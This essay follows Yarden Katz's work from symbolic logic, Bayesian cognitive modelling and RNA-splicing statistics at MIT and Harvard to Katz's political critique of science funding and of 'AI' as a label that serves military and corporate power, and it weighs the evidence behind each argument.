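# Yarden Katz: from MIT cognitive science to the political critique of AI

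## Scientific training and research at MIT and Harvard

Yarden Katz, who now also publishes as Yarden Azoulay Katz, trained as a scientist at MIT, worked in systems biology at Harvard Medical School, and teaches American culture and digital studies at the University of Michigan. Readers outside biology mostly know Katz from a 2012 interview with the linguist Noam Chomsky on what had gone wrong in artificial intelligence, or from *Artificial Whiteness* (2020), in which Katz argues that "artificial intelligence" is a shifting label that serves empire, capital and white supremacy. These works use some specialist terms. Cognitive science is the study of the mind through the representations and computations that produce perception, language and thought. Behaviourism is the view that learned associations between stimuli, actions and rewards can explain behaviour without any description of inner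 mental structure. Racial capitalism is Cedric Robinson's thesis that capitalism developed through racial hierarchy and depends on it.

Katz received a PhD in 2014 from MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences, with a thesis about RNA-binding proteins and cancer. Only one of Katz's scientific papers is plainly about how people think. It is therefore only partly right to describe Katz as a cognitive scientist who turned against AI.

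### Logic for the web

The oldest entries on Katz's own list of work, *Publications*, are papers about logic and the web, apparently from before 2008. The best known describes Pellet, a program that draws inferences from descriptions of concepts written in OWL, the Web Ontology Language. OWL is a formal language for stating what concepts mean and how they relate. Pellet handles OWL-DL, a version that limits what one can express so that a program can always finish working out what follows. Given that every shark is a fish and every fish is an animal, a program like Pellet derives that every shark is an animal. It can also detect that a description contradicts itself.

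Several of Katz's other early papers deal with a weakness of this kind of logic, in which a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one. People often withdraw conclusions. Someone who knows that a shop opens on weekdays expects it to be open on Monday, and drops that expectation on learning that Monday is a holiday. The papers include a "nonmonotonic" extension to OWL (a logic that allows such withdrawals), a paper on revising a stock of beliefs, and one on trust in social networks that uses default rules. This work belongs to the older, symbolic form of AI.

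### A model of common-sense knowledge

By 2008 Katz was at MIT, writing with a group that included the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. *Modeling Semantic Cognition as Logical Dimensionality Reduction* (Katz, Goodman and colleagues, 2008) examines how people organise their knowledge of a domain, such as family relations or kinds of animal, so that they can say sensible things about a case they have barely seen.

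Two traditions had answers, but both had flaws. In the symbolic account of Allan Collins and Ross Quillian (1969), categories form a tree and properties pass down the branches, so "breathes" needs storing only once, at "animal". This is compact, but it copes badly with noise, exceptions and graded similarity, and it lacked a working account of how anyone learns the tree. Connectionist models, which are networks of simple units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections, handle noise well but have trouble with an inference that people find trivial. Anyone who learns that kibos have omulums, and then that tufas are kibos, would conclude that tufas probably have omulums. The standard network did not produce this inference automatically, because it stored "kibo" in one set of units when the word was the subject of a statement and in another when it was the object. Katz and colleagues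 added that someone might design a network without this fault.

Their alternative keeps the logic and puts probability on top. A "theory" of a domain has a few hidden core facts and some laws, and the laws generate everything observable. In the kinship theory the core facts say who is female, who is married to whom and who is whose child; the laws then yield mothers, sons, husbands and so on. The learner sees only some of the observable facts and has to work backwards to the core. For any question q, such as whether Mary is Jon's spouse, the model computes

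P(q | observations) ∝ Σ P(q | C) × P(observations | C) × P(C),

where the sum runs over every possible set of core facts C. When there are too many sets to add up, a program samples them instead. "Dimensionality reduction" in the title refers to the compression: many observed facts shrink to a few core ones.

The middle factor does a lot of the work. The model treats each observation as a random draw from all the facts that would be true under C. If C makes 20 facts true, any one of them has a probability of 1/20; if C makes 50 true, 1/50. A hypothesis that implies a great deal therefore pays for it, unless the observations bear it out. (A small leftover probability for false statements lets the model tolerate errors in the data.)

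In the family example, a and b are both parents of c, and d is a daughter of a. The model makes the inductive leap that a and b are married, then deduces that d is also b's daughter. In the animal example, the model is given properties only for the lowest-level categories (canaries, eagles, sharks and salmon) and recovers the full tree, with "has wings" attached to "bird". It can then infer that a new creature known only to be a fish swims and breathes. The model also makes the kind of graded judgements that critics had thought impossible for symbolic approaches. After observing a property once in one species, it rates the property as more likely in close relatives than in distant ones, and as very unlikely to hold across the whole tree.

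The quantitative test used an artificial tree with 7 categories and 7 properties, which gives 98 possible statements, 27 of them true. Katz and colleagues showed the model a random share of the true statements and counted its mistakes over all 98. Given only 16 true statements, it got about 91 of the 98 right, averaged over five trials. A program that memorised those 16 and called everything else false would get 87 right, because 71 of the statements are false. The model improved on that by only about four statements.

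All of this assumes that the learner already has the laws. Learning them is harder, and to study it the paper compares eight versions of the animal theory, which include or omit three features: that "is a" carries over from one level to the next, that properties pass down, and that each category has a single parent. The prior favours theories that are short to write down, but the full theory still scored highest because it explained the data much better. However, the eight candidates were written by hand, and the paper leaves open how a learner would find good ones among all possible theories. The study also had no human subjects, and Katz and colleagues left laboratory comparison to future work. The paper therefore shows that this kind of machinery can make human-looking inferences in small worlds, but it doesn't establish whether people have it.

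### The doctorate: RNA and cancer

Katz (2014) wrote his thesis, *Functional and computational analysis of RNA-binding proteins and their roles in cancer*, under two biologists, Christopher Burge and Rudolf Jaenisch. The main text presents a computational method for measuring RNA and an experimental study of a family of proteins called Musashi. The thesis covers the nervous system mainly in two appendices, one on gene activity in the mouse olfactory bulb and another on growing neural stem cells in culture.

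To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA, cuts out some stretches and joins the rest, a process called splicing. The stretches that can stay in are called exons. Often the cell can either keep or skip a particular exon, so one gene produces several versions of RNA, called isoforms, which can lead to different proteins. The quantity of interest is the fraction of a gene's RNA that keeps the exon, usually written Ψ (psi), for "percent spliced in".

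Sequencing machines do not read RNA molecules whole. They return millions of short fragments, or reads, and the most telling ones span a junction where two exons meet. RNA that keeps the exon has two such junctions, one on each side of it. RNA that skips the exon has one, where the two neighbours join directly. Say a sample yields 30 reads across the two "keep" junctions and 5 across the "skip" junction. The version with two junctions had twice as many chances to produce a read, so one first halves its count:

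Ψ = (30/2) / ((30/2) + 5) = 15/20 = 0.75.

About three quarters of the gene's RNA keeps the exon. Without the halving the answer would be 30/35, or 0.86, which is too high.

This estimate ignores most of the data, since most reads do not cross one of these three junctions. It also gives no measure of its uncertainty. Read counts of 6 and 1 would also give exactly 0.75, with a fifth of the evidence. The paper "Analysis and design of RNA sequencing experiments for identifying isoform regulation" addresses both problems with a Bayesian model, which Katz and coworkers released as the program MISO (Mixture-of-Isoforms).

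MISO uses a model of how isoforms produce reads to compute the probability that each read came from one isoform or another. This lets it also use reads that fit both isoforms, as *Predominant contribution of cis-regulatory divergence in the evolution of mouse alternative splicing* notes. A single read from a neighbouring exon doesn't show which isoform it came from, but if the optional exon is as densely covered by reads as its neighbours, the cell must be keeping it nearly every time. MISO treats Ψ as uncertain and returns a distribution over its possible values, as *Transcriptomic analysis reveals a controlling mechanism for NLRP3 and IL-17A*, a study of colitis, explains. It does this by drawing a long series of samples in which probable values come up more often. The distribution is fairly narrow with 30 and 5 reads but wide with 6 and 1.

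Biologists can also use the method to compare two samples. MISO reports a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a real difference in Ψ than no difference. Users choose their own cut-offs. The mouse study required a Bayes factor above 5 in every replicate and an average change in Ψ above 0.1, while the colitis study used thresholds of 10 and 0.2. A software review, *Comprehensive Overview of Computational Tools for Alternative Splicing Analysis*, credits MISO with robust statistics and high validation rates but notes that it needs more memory and processing power than similar tools.

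This is the same style of reasoning as in the 2008 paper. In that paper, hidden core facts generate the statements that a learner observes, while here hidden proportions of RNA generate the reads. Both use Bayes' rule to work backward from the observations to what generated them.

Katz first used the framework to study the targets of hnRNP H, a protein found throughout the body that influences splicing. He then relied on it heavily to study the Musashi proteins, which also bind RNA and were poorly understood at the time, in stem cells and cancer cells. The resulting paper, "Musashi proteins are post-transcriptional regulators of the epithelial-luminal cell state", reports that these proteins help govern whether a cell has the character of an epithelial-luminal cell, which lines an organ or duct and faces the hollow inside. They do this by acting on RNA after the cell has copied it from the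 gene, rather than by switching genes on or off at the DNA. A later paper on Katz's list links one member of the family, MSI2, to the transformation of the intestinal lining, meaning a turn towards cancer.

### Harvard, and inference inside cells

By 2016 Katz held a fellowship in systems biology at Harvard Medical School. Systems biology studies how the many parts of a cell or organism behave together, usually with mathematical models. This fellowship overlapped with a second Harvard post at the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, which named Katz among its incoming fellows for the 2016–17 academic year. Katz planned to study the politics and culture of sharing in biomedical science there. According to the center's *Annual Report Academic Year 2016–2017*, Katz did serve as a fellow, and fellowships run for one academic year unless extended. Katz's was not extended, and for 2017–18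 the center listed Katz as a returning affiliate, a looser tie that former fellows often keep.

Katz spent the fellowship on patents, science journalism and research funding, which connects it to the essays on how science is run. Katz was at the Berkman Klein Center in January 2017, when it and the MIT Media Lab became the anchor institutions of a new fund for the ethics and governance of AI, with an initial $27 million. Katz was not yet keeping a distance from the term "AI". A profile at the journal publisher PeerJ, which mentions both Harvard posts, describes Katz's scientific interests as "at the interface between artificial intelligence and biology".

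"Probabilistic adaptation in changing microbial environments", "Embodying probabilistic inference in biochemical circuits" and "Probabilistic Inference with Polymerizing Biochemical Circuits" examine whether a cell could perform probabilistic inference. In the earlier work, a scientist or a model of a person did the inferring. For example, a microbe's surroundings might switch between two sugars. The microbe has only noisy chemical signals to indicate which sugar is coming, and making the wrong enzymes is wasteful. If both sugars are equally likely beforehand, and a signal arrives that is three times as common with the first sugar as with the second, the estimated probability of the first should rise from 0.5 to 0.75. To make this update, a cell would need chemistry that has the same effect as the calculation, such as molecules whose amounts represent the probabilities and reactions that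 change those amounts as signals arrive.

The order of *Publications* suggests that for some years Katz was criticising the AI industry while still publishing on probabilistic inference. The list gives no years for these papers, but it runs roughly from newest to oldest. The paper on microbes is listed just after an essay on science journalism that Katz published during the Berkman Klein year. Next comes "Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution", an early attack on the AI industry, followed by the first paper on biochemical circuits, two pieces on the economics of science, and the second circuits paper. The two newest entries are both political essays, one on intelligence testing under racial capitalism and one on eugenics and Passover.

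## The Chomsky interview and the essays on how science is run

On April 9, 2012, Katz, then a doctoral student, interviewed Noam Chomsky at MIT about artificial intelligence and its direction. Chomsky had criticised the field a year earlier at "Brains, Minds and Machines", a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary. According to *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky*, a 2011 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, the other panellists were Marvin Minsky, Patrick Winston, Emilio Bizzi, Barbara Partee and Sydney Brenner. When the psychologist Steven Pinker asked about the success of probabilistic models, Chomsky answered that researchers were counting the approximation of "unanalyzed data" as success, a notion he said was new in the history of science.

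The Atlantic published the interview that November. *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong* (Katz, 2012) begins with a long introduction by Katz. The introduction is worth distinguishing from Chomsky's answers because Katz and Chomsky don't always make the same case.

### Marr's levels and the view from the window

Katz's introduction relies on David Marr, an MIT neuroscientist who held that one can understand a complex biological system at three levels. The computational level defines the task as a relation between inputs and outputs. In vision, the input might be the image on the retina and the output the identities of the objects in it. The algorithmic level describes the procedure that turns the input into the output, and the implementation level describes how cells carry out that procedure. Katz contrasts this approach with the behaviourism of B. F. Skinner, who tried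 to explain even language through associations.

Chomsky thought Marr's scheme suited systems that process an input, such as vision, but not arithmetic or language, which he regarded as bodies of knowledge. For example, one way to add 7 and 6 is to go up to 10 and then add what is left over. He considered this a procedure for using arithmetical knowledge, which he thought had no steps of its own.

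The introduction reports Chomsky's symposium criticism as a charge that AI had gone back to something like behaviourism, with better computers. In his answers, Chomsky instead directs the complaint about associations at neuroscientists, who look for strengthened connections between neurons when, in his view, they should start by asking what the brain computes. He criticises AI researchers for what they count as success.

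Chomsky asked Katz to imagine someone who wants to abolish the physics department and do physics the "right" way, by taking endless video of what is happening outside the window, feeding it into the biggest and fastest computer, and running a complex statistical analysis. He granted that this would predict what happens next much better than physicists ever will, because they spend their time on things like frictionless planes. But it wouldn't give anyone the kind of understanding that science has aimed at since Galileo. He thought most statistical work on language was like this. A model can match the archives of The Wall Street Journal more and more closely, he said, "but you learn nothing about the language".

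Katz had a stake in this because he built Bayesian models, and Chomsky's imaginary project used "Bayesian this and that". Katz suggested a compromise, in which the mind holds rich symbolic structures and probability is just the "glue" between them and noisy data. That is close to the design of the 2008 model of common-sense knowledge. Chomsky replied that he had nothing against probability, but that it doesn't explain what a learner is looking for. He said an ape can do roughly the same statistics as a human infant, yet only the infant picks language out of the surrounding noise. He also gave the example "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim". Listeners attach "instinctively" to "swim", even though "fly" is closer and makes more sense, so they must be following the sentence's structure rather than its word order.

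Katz asked Chomsky whether it had been a good idea for AI to replace logic and nonmonotonic reasoning, the subject of Katz's early papers, with statistics. Chomsky said he had been very sceptical of the older work too, because it tried to reproduce systems that people barely understood.

### Norvig's defence of statistics

Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, had already replied to the symposium remarks in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011). He had spent about 14 years trying to make language models work with logical rules before switching to probability.

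Much of the essay is about what statistical models can do. In 1957 Chomsky had pointed out that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse are not, though English speakers had encountered neither. Norvig trained a crude model on books from 1800 to 1954, and it rated the grammatical version about 10,000 times more probable. He agrees with Chomsky that simple chains of word probabilities cannot capture all of English, but points out that they are only one kind of probabilistic model. He also thinks Chomsky was wrong to concentrate on speakers, who know what they want to say. A listener gets a noisy signal and has to work out what the speaker most likely meant, which is a problem of probability.

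Norvig then turns to the claim about the history of science. He went through current issues of the journals *Science* and *Cell*, and the 2010 Nobel Prizes in science, and judged that every item was more about modelling the world accurately than about providing insight. He admits that the sorting was his own, and adds that every item had some theoretical component. His better argument is the ideal gas law, which summarises the motions of molecules statistically instead of following each one. The law gives both good predictions and insight, so the two can go together.

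A model can predict accurately without giving much insight, as one of Norvig's own examples shows. In a trillion words of English text, the rule "I before E" gives the right order about 79% of the time, and adding "except after C" lowers that to 75%. A large table of letter sequences could predict the order far more accurately, but Norvig concedes that it would not offer concise insight into how spelling works.

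The dispute is about whether prediction counts as scientific understanding. For Norvig, a model that predicts well has probably captured something true about the world, even if nobody can work out the reasons from its billions of parameters. Chomsky wants the underlying principles. He had already conceded that such models could work as engineering, so their great improvement since then doesn't by itself refute him. However, his claim that "you learn nothing" was too strong. Norvig's experiment shows that ordinary text carries more information about grammar than Chomsky had supposed, though it doesn't show that people use that information. *Straw men and Bee Science*, another Language Log post, mostly sided with Norvig.

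### The same worry about genomics

Katz's contribution was to extend the argument to biology. Cheap sequencing had let biologists observe thousands of genes at once, and many hoped that enough data and good statistics would separate the signal from the noise. Katz, whose own thesis relied on sequencing data, thought biology was taking the same risk as AI, since both fields were trying to reverse-engineer a system that is still largely not understood. The introduction quotes Brenner, a Nobel-winning geneticist, who called systems biology "low input, high throughput, no output science".

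In the interview Katz sometimes takes this further than Chomsky does. Chomsky says that no biologist would study digestion by collecting data from stomachs in every condition and running statistics on it. Katz answers that biologists do exactly that when they compare sick people with healthy ones, and calls it "a highly fundable approach, because you're claiming to study sick people". When Chomsky allows that chemical interactions might explain how an organism develops, Katz objects that a biologist who shows that a gene has to be turned on has "simply found a switch".

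The remark about funding is as close as the interview gets to the politics of science. Katz wanted to know what makes a good explanation, and didn't ask who benefits from the research or whom it harms. One reason Katz gives for doing the interview is that journalists kept asking Chomsky about foreign policy and hardly ever about science.

### Against storytelling

Katz also brought up Gregor Mendel, who worked out a theory of inheritance from noisy counts of his plants. Chomsky approved, and noted that Mendel had thrown out a lot of data that didn't fit: "you don't put it in your papers". A year later Katz published a letter attacking papers that leave such data out.

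The letter responded to *Storytelling* (Krzywinski and Cairo, 2013), a one-page column in the journal *Nature Methods*. Krzywinski and Cairo advised scientists to build their figures like stories, with conflict and resolution, and to drop any detail that does not advance the plot. They warned that it is "risky" to invite readers to draw their own conclusions. One of their examples starts with ten numbers in two rows. They sort the numbers into three ranges to show clearly that few values lie in the middle. Five are 30 or below, one is between 31 and 60, and four are above 60. They also mention that the numbers in the first row are all odd and those in the second are all even, but readers cannot see this in the finished figure.

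Katz (2013), in *Against storytelling of scientific results*, replied that nearly every biological experiment allows several interpretations, and that storytelling hides this. Readers have to search a supplement for the awkward results, which often matter most to anyone planning to follow up the work. Storytelling also affects which experiments people do. Katz described scientists saying in the break room that it would be "a great story" if one molecule regulated another by a novel mechanism, and so choosing the finding they would like before they have established it. Katz wanted scientists to write about models and the evidence for and against each, and wanted editors and reviewers to reward those who did. Katz had no objection to using stories to recount how a discovery came about.

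The journal ran a piece supporting the column in the same issue, and the argument continued elsewhere. On the podcast Data Stories' *Visual Storytelling w/ Alberto Cairo and Robert Kosara*, Cairo said that scientists had disagreed "for good reason" and that he had become more careful with the word. He now separated a narrative, which connects causes and effects, from a story, which adds drama. Martin Krzywinski held to his position, writing in *BD Genomics stereoscopic art exhibit* that science "cannot move forward without storytelling". *Storytelling is dead, long live narrative* (2014) was written by a teacher who set the column and Katz's letter as an exam question in a technical writing class. Every student came out against storytelling, which stunned the teacher, who pointed out that experiments and stories are both about causes.

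Kosara's more serious objection, made on the podcast, was that discovering something and communicating it are different activities, so a story told afterwards needn't corrupt the research. Katz's break-room example counters this, because in it the story comes first. But the example is an anecdote, and the letter has no data on how often this happens.

Storytelling prevailed in practice. Sanes (2019) told scientists in *Tell me a story* that articles are easier to understand when they tell a story. *Ten simple rules for making the supplement increase your paper’s impact*, a guide from June 2026, reports that virtually all textbooks on scientific writing treat it as storytelling, and recommends keeping technical detail from interrupting the story. *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a 2019 lecture, describes "a serious tension" between reporting everything and writing something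 people will remember.

### Who gets the money

Katz's next project used the methods of economics. During the Berkman Klein year, he and the economist Ulrich Matter studied grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research in the United States. *On the Biomedical Elite* (Katz and Matter, 2017) gave the first results, and the journal version, "Metrics of Inequality: The Concentration of Resources in the U.S. Biomedical Elite" (Katz and Matter, 2019), followed two years later. The figures here come from the 2017 version.

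The data cover nearly 90,000 principal investigators (the scientists who run laboratories) at about 2,700 organisations from 1985 to 2015. Katz and Matter spread each grant evenly over its years, divided shared grants equally, and treated the result as each investigator's income. They then calculated the Palma ratio, which is the top 10%'s share of funding divided by the bottom 40%'s share.

| NIH research funding in 2010 | Top 10% | Bottom 40% |
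|---|---|---|
| Investigators: share of funds | 40.0% | 11.1% |
| Investigators: median funding | $1.45 million | $140,000 |
| Organisations: share of funds | 78.1% | 0.6% |

For investigators, the ratio was between 2 and 2.5 from 1985 to 1995 and about 3.6 (40.0/11.1) in 2010. Inequality eased after 2010, and Katz and Matter attribute this partly to changes in NIH policy.

They also followed new investigators for eight years and counted how many of those years each spent in the rank where they started. Those who started in the top 10% stayed there for 58% of the time, compared with 27% in a simulation that handed out grants at random. Those who started in the bottom 40% also stayed in their starting rank longer than they would have by chance, but the effect was much smaller.

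Better-funded investigators had more publications and citations, and those who published in the most prestigious journals had more funding. The top 10% of patent-holding organisations owned about 80% of the patents from NIH-funded work. Katz and Matter conclude that funders and universities that judge scientists by these metrics are largely rewarding past funding, which makes the inequality worse.

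The persistence at the top doesn't show that the NIH funds the wrong people. Good scientists may attract money and also write good papers, and a system that always picked the best people would also keep the same people at the top more often than a lottery would. Katz and Matter don't claim to have identified causes. They argue that because money helps to produce papers and citations, nobody can use those counts to prove that the money was well spent. I think this holds even if the best scientists do get the most money. The study also leaves out private funding and everyone whose applications failed, so it probably understates the inequality.

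### Entrepreneurial science

Katz's objection had become openly political by the time of *Entrepreneurial Science*, a 2018 talk that appeared as an essay in November 2020. Katz uses "entrepreneurial science" to mean research organised around markets, patents, metrics and self-promotion. The essay is mostly about American academic biomedicine, and Katz admits that the concept may not be "the most analytically accurate".

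Katz begins with the historian Steven Shapin, whose book *The Scientific Life* (2008) treats the scientific entrepreneur as the next stage in a long history. Shapin describes a party at the University of California, San Diego, where scientists mingle with venture capitalists and patent lawyers, and he sees the university as doing one of its acknowledged jobs. There is a good case for this view. Entrepreneurs take risks with knowledge that might otherwise go unused, often without knowing whether anyone will want the product. They bring well-paid jobs and tax revenue to a region. Shapin also thinks their networks have little to do with religion, school or parental wealth. If so, commerce would be more open than the old-boy networks. And a university discovery can't treat patients until someone pays to turn it into a drug, which a patent gives them a reason to do.

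Shapin praises the biotech company Genentech, and Katz replies with an episode that Shapin leaves out. On New Year's Eve in 1978, men from Genentech, who had failed to clone the gene for human growth hormone, sneaked into a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, and took it from the freezer. One of them, Peter Seeburg, admitted this two decades later. The episode undermines the picture of harmonious cooperation, but it doesn't show that patients would have got the drug without a company.

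Katz's example from UCLA is stronger because it involves no burglary. Chemists there used public money to develop a prostate cancer drug, and the university patented it and sold the patent to a biotech company that Pfizer later acquired. The company went to court in India against a law that would have allowed cheaper generics, and UCLA joined the challenge. Katz, citing a 2018 article by the journalist Alexander Zaitchik, writes that Indian patients would have to pay over $100,000 a year. The argument from risk is weak here because the public had paid for the discovery, and a price few Indian patients could afford would add little to the company's reward.

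Katz argues that the same market thinking extends to individual scientists, who learn to treat themselves as portfolios of publications, citations, patents, data sets and software. The NIH has considered measuring "citations per dollar". The publisher of *Nature* ranks institutions and charges them for help in climbing its rankings. Katz also returns to storytelling, now calling it a marketing discourse for getting into prestigious journals and onto social media. Katz explains the 2012 worry about genomics in economic terms as well, arguing that biologists design experiments around sequencing because it can grow to serve a commercial market in personalised medicine.

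Katz contrasts all this with "commoning", the historian Peter Linebaugh's term for making resources available for everyone's use. Laboratory workers keep the shared enzymes in order, pass on reagents and data, and cite one another for free. Google Scholar collects those citations and turns them into scores for ranking people, while blocking bulk downloads of the data. Katz defines entrepreneurial science as what arises when people exploit the commons as much as they can while hindering the sharing that sustains it. He writes that there would be "nothing left for entrepreneurs to steal" if the sharing stopped.

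This is the most original part of the essay, and it was probably influenced by where Katz was working. Katz writes "from the midst of scientific inquiry" and wants to describe violence against scientists as well as the violence science does to others. The essay quotes unnamed researchers at length. One says that a group leader squeezed students "like lemons", and another was told that anyone who couldn't work 80 hours a week would never make it in academia. Katz also describes postdocs on short contracts and foreign researchers whose visas depend on their supervisors. These passages are the best evidence for why Katz moved from criticising explanations to criticising institutions. But Katz doesn't describe a personal turning point, and already had doubts about data-driven science in 2012.

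Some of the larger claims are much less well supported. The economist Jean-Baptiste Say defined an entrepreneur as someone who moves resources to where they yield more. Katz calls this a sanitised description of exploitation, but that criticism assumes the resources were taken unfairly. Katz also asserts that a science run on entrepreneurial lines "will produce racist, gendered, and classed theories". The main examples are genetic studies of traits such as same-sex sexual behaviour, but they don't show that commerce was the cause. Katz notes elsewhere in the essay that American universities profited from stolen land long before the commercial turn of the 1970s and 1980s.

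Because of that longer history, Katz doesn't think better patent rules would be enough. One book on the subject proposes that universities should put some of their patent income back into research and education, which Katz dismisses as capitalism "with a friendlier face". Following the journalist David Dickson, who wrote about the politics of science in 1984, Katz wants scientists to democratise the laboratory as part of a wider movement over wealth and power. Katz says little in the essay about how such a laboratory would choose its projects or pay for them.

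## Artificial Whiteness and the argument that AI is a political label

A few months after the Berkman Klein fellowship ended, Katz (2017) argued in *Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution* that the sudden excitement about AI came largely from a change of name. Technology companies had spent years promoting "big data", the statistical analysis of huge, centralised stores of information. According to Katz, they now sold the same work as "AI", and universities and journalists accepted the new name without asking what it meant.

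### From "big data" to "AI"

Katz counted how often "artificial intelligence" and "big data" appeared in academic and media sources. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" rose most sharply in 2013, when "big data" was already popular. At NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, the share of papers that mentioned AI roughly doubled between 2005 and 2015. Katz also listed eleven academics who had gone to run AI laboratories at companies such as Google, Apple and Uber. All had published at NIPS, one of them 58 times, and Katz took this as a sign that the companies were hiring data analysts and calling the result AI. In *Artificial Whiteness*, Katz (2020) later added the example of the Global Big Data Conference, which was founded in 2013 and renamed itself the Global Artificial Intelligence Conference within a few years.

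The date matters because 2013 was also the year Edward Snowden revealed how the US National Security Agency collected data through companies such as Google and Microsoft. "Big data" began to suggest surveillance, while "AI" suggested clever machines. But word counts can't show that anyone switched labels for this reason. The switch could instead be explained by neural networks, which had become much better at recognising images in 2012. As Katz mentions, the press had treated neural networks as AI in the 1980s, so some of the eleven academics were regaining an old label.

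Second, Katz argues that confusion about AI's powers served as a pretext for neoliberal policies, which extend markets and shrink public provision. He cites the entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan, who expected AI to destroy jobs and proposed cutting corporate taxes and restructuring Social Security. He also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that education probably has diminishing returns. This example is weaker because Bostrom was discussing how to produce superintelligence, not school funding.

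The paper also connects AI to the metrics that Katz attacks in the essays on entrepreneurial science. An AI system needs a score to maximise, so someone must decide how to score good science before AI can guide scientists. Google already collects citations, which could be used for that score.

### A name that attracted military money

*Artificial Whiteness* extends the argument back to the 1950s. Katz argues that while the meaning of "AI" kept changing, AI always served the American military and, later, large corporations.

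The mathematician John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" for a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College. He had considered "cybernetics", the study of feedback in animals and machines, but didn't want to accept its founder, Norbert Wiener, as his field's guru. The new name appealed to funders. Heinz von Foerster, who ran a cybernetics programme at the University of Illinois, recalled Pentagon officials telling him that they couldn't fund him unless he was interested in "intelligence". Katz used a freedom of information request to get grant records from 1963 to 2017 from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. MIT, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute received over 70 percent of DARPA's AI funding between 1970 and 1980.

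Meanwhile the contents of the field changed almost completely. *Computers and Thought*, an influential 1963 collection of AI papers, left out neural networks because its editors considered them too speculative. By the early 1990s neural networks were the standard example of AI. A survey of researchers in the early 1980s produced 143 definitions of AI. After the Gulf War of 1990–91, AI researchers claimed credit for the software that had scheduled the movement of troops and supplies. The roboticist Hans Moravec counted even the packing of transport planes as AI, on the grounds that people had once considered it an AI problem.

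Katz concludes that "AI" means whatever can serve American power at the time. The book has very good evidence that the label is unstable but thinner evidence that American power explains its changes, partly because Katz offers an "illustrative tour" of the history and chooses mostly military examples. By Katz's own account, cybernetics also catered to war, so usefulness to the military can't explain why AI got funding and cybernetics lost it. The book also describes two influential AI researchers, Joseph Weizenbaum and Terry Winograd, who refused military funding altogether.

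### The three forgeries

Katz uses "epistemic forgery" to mean a false picture of knowledge or intelligence on which AI's authority rests. The book describes three of them.

The first is the "view from nowhere", the idea that AI captures an intelligence that doesn't depend on who is thinking. In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver, a program that worked through logical puzzles, and treated it as a model of human problem-solving. The scholar Alison Adam later inferred that their human subjects were students at an elite American university, nearly all male and probably white and middle-class. Katz also cites a diagram from Newell and Simon's 1972 book that places "Man" above other primates, American culture above French and Chinese, and "Student" above "Worker" and "Hippie". Katz reads all of these as rankings. The column with "Man" above other primates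 makes that reading plausible, but a vertical list has to put its items in some order even if no ranking is intended.

The second forgery is the claim that machines have matched or surpassed human thought. Most of the evidence against it comes from the 2017 paper. Google's DeepMind had trained a program on Atari games for the equivalent of about 38 days, yet a person with two hours of practice could beat it at games that need long-term planning. Katz also ran Google's image-captioning program, Show and Tell, on photographs that make sense only to someone who knows some history. One shows a Palestinian man at a checkpoint lifting his shirt so that an Israeli soldier can see he is unarmed. The program described people standing on a "snow covered slope". Another shows US marshals escorting Ruby Bridges, a six-year-old Black girl, to a desegregated school in 1960. The program captioned it "a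 group of men standing next to each other".

These failures are striking, but Katz chose the photographs to produce them, just as Google chose easier ones for its demonstrations, so neither selection shows how often the system fails. Google's method of rating the captions is better evidence. Its researchers reported that the workers they paid to rate captions agreed only 65 percent of the time, and the researchers averaged the scores when the workers disagreed. Katz points out that someone in Ramallah may see a checkpoint differently from someone in London, and averaging hides the difference.

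The third forgery is that a computation reaches the truth on its own and people only start it. Katz traces this idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek and to Skinner. Hayek held that the market uses knowledge no person or committee could possess, so nobody controls its results. Skinner claimed that behavioural scientists control only the environment, never the people in it. In both cases an elite arranges the system and then denies responsibility for the results. Katz thinks AI companies do the same when they train a program with rewards, a method Katz calls behaviourist, and then say that nobody can understand the program's decisions.

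Katz prefers Weizenbaum's description of a large program as a bureaucracy. Many people build its parts, often haphazardly, and people decide what counts as data, whether the output is right and when to fix the program. This description is the most useful part of the chapter. A court that relies on a risk score has chosen to do so, and it can't blame the software, however complicated the software is.

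### Facial recognition and "carceral-positive logic"

Katz rejects most work on AI bias for the same reason. Katz uses the term "carceral-positive logic" for reform proposals that make prisons and policing look progressive without challenging them. In *AI, whiteness, and capitalism*, a DigiLabour interview from after the protests of summer 2020, Katz explains the term using the example of facial recognition.

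In *Artificial Whiteness* Katz writes that measuring and correcting racial and gender bias in face recognition "ultimately enhances the carceral eye", a line that Gregory Laynor quotes in a review for the journal *Information & Culture*. Suppose researchers find that a program makes more mistakes with Black women's faces than with white men's, and the company closes the gap by retraining it on more photographs of Black women. The researchers and the company can now present the product as fairer, but if the police use it mainly against Black people, the improvement has made it easier for them to find the people they already target most. Katz told DigiLabour that Google had "preyed on" homeless Black people in Atlanta to collect less biased data, and that a company whose software helps Israel track Palestinians had defended its products in similar terms.

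Activists in several cities asked for a ban instead of a fix to the software. According to Katz, the experts who had wanted to fix it then had to change their position and support the activists.

The example shows that equal accuracy doesn't make a program just, but accuracy still matters. If the police are going to use the program anyway, fewer false matches would mean fewer arrests of innocent people. Evidence of bias can also help people who want a ban, since it is easier to persuade a city council to drop a program that doesn't work. Whether bias research entrenches facial recognition or helps to end it depends on what cities do with the findings, and Katz has no systematic evidence on that.

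### The dispute with the ethics centres

Katz mainly criticises university centres that study the social effects of AI. One of these, AI Now, founded at New York University in 2017, had backing from Microsoft, and several of its core members worked or had worked for Microsoft or Google. Katz argues that such centres accept their sponsors' premise that AI is a powerful new force, then present themselves as the ones to manage it.

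In 2019 AI Now published "Dirty Data, Bad Predictions", a report on police departments already under federal investigation. It warned that records of unlawful policing would corrupt any software that used them to predict crime. Katz objects that the report criticises Chicago's unlawful uses of stop-and-frisk but doesn't oppose stop-and-frisk itself, and that it calls for more federal oversight, whereas Katz wants people to question policing altogether. But the report appeared in a law review, where a focus on unlawful conduct is natural. It also said, as Katz acknowledges, that no simple technical fix would make the data unbiased, which is quite different from telling police to fix their software and carry on.

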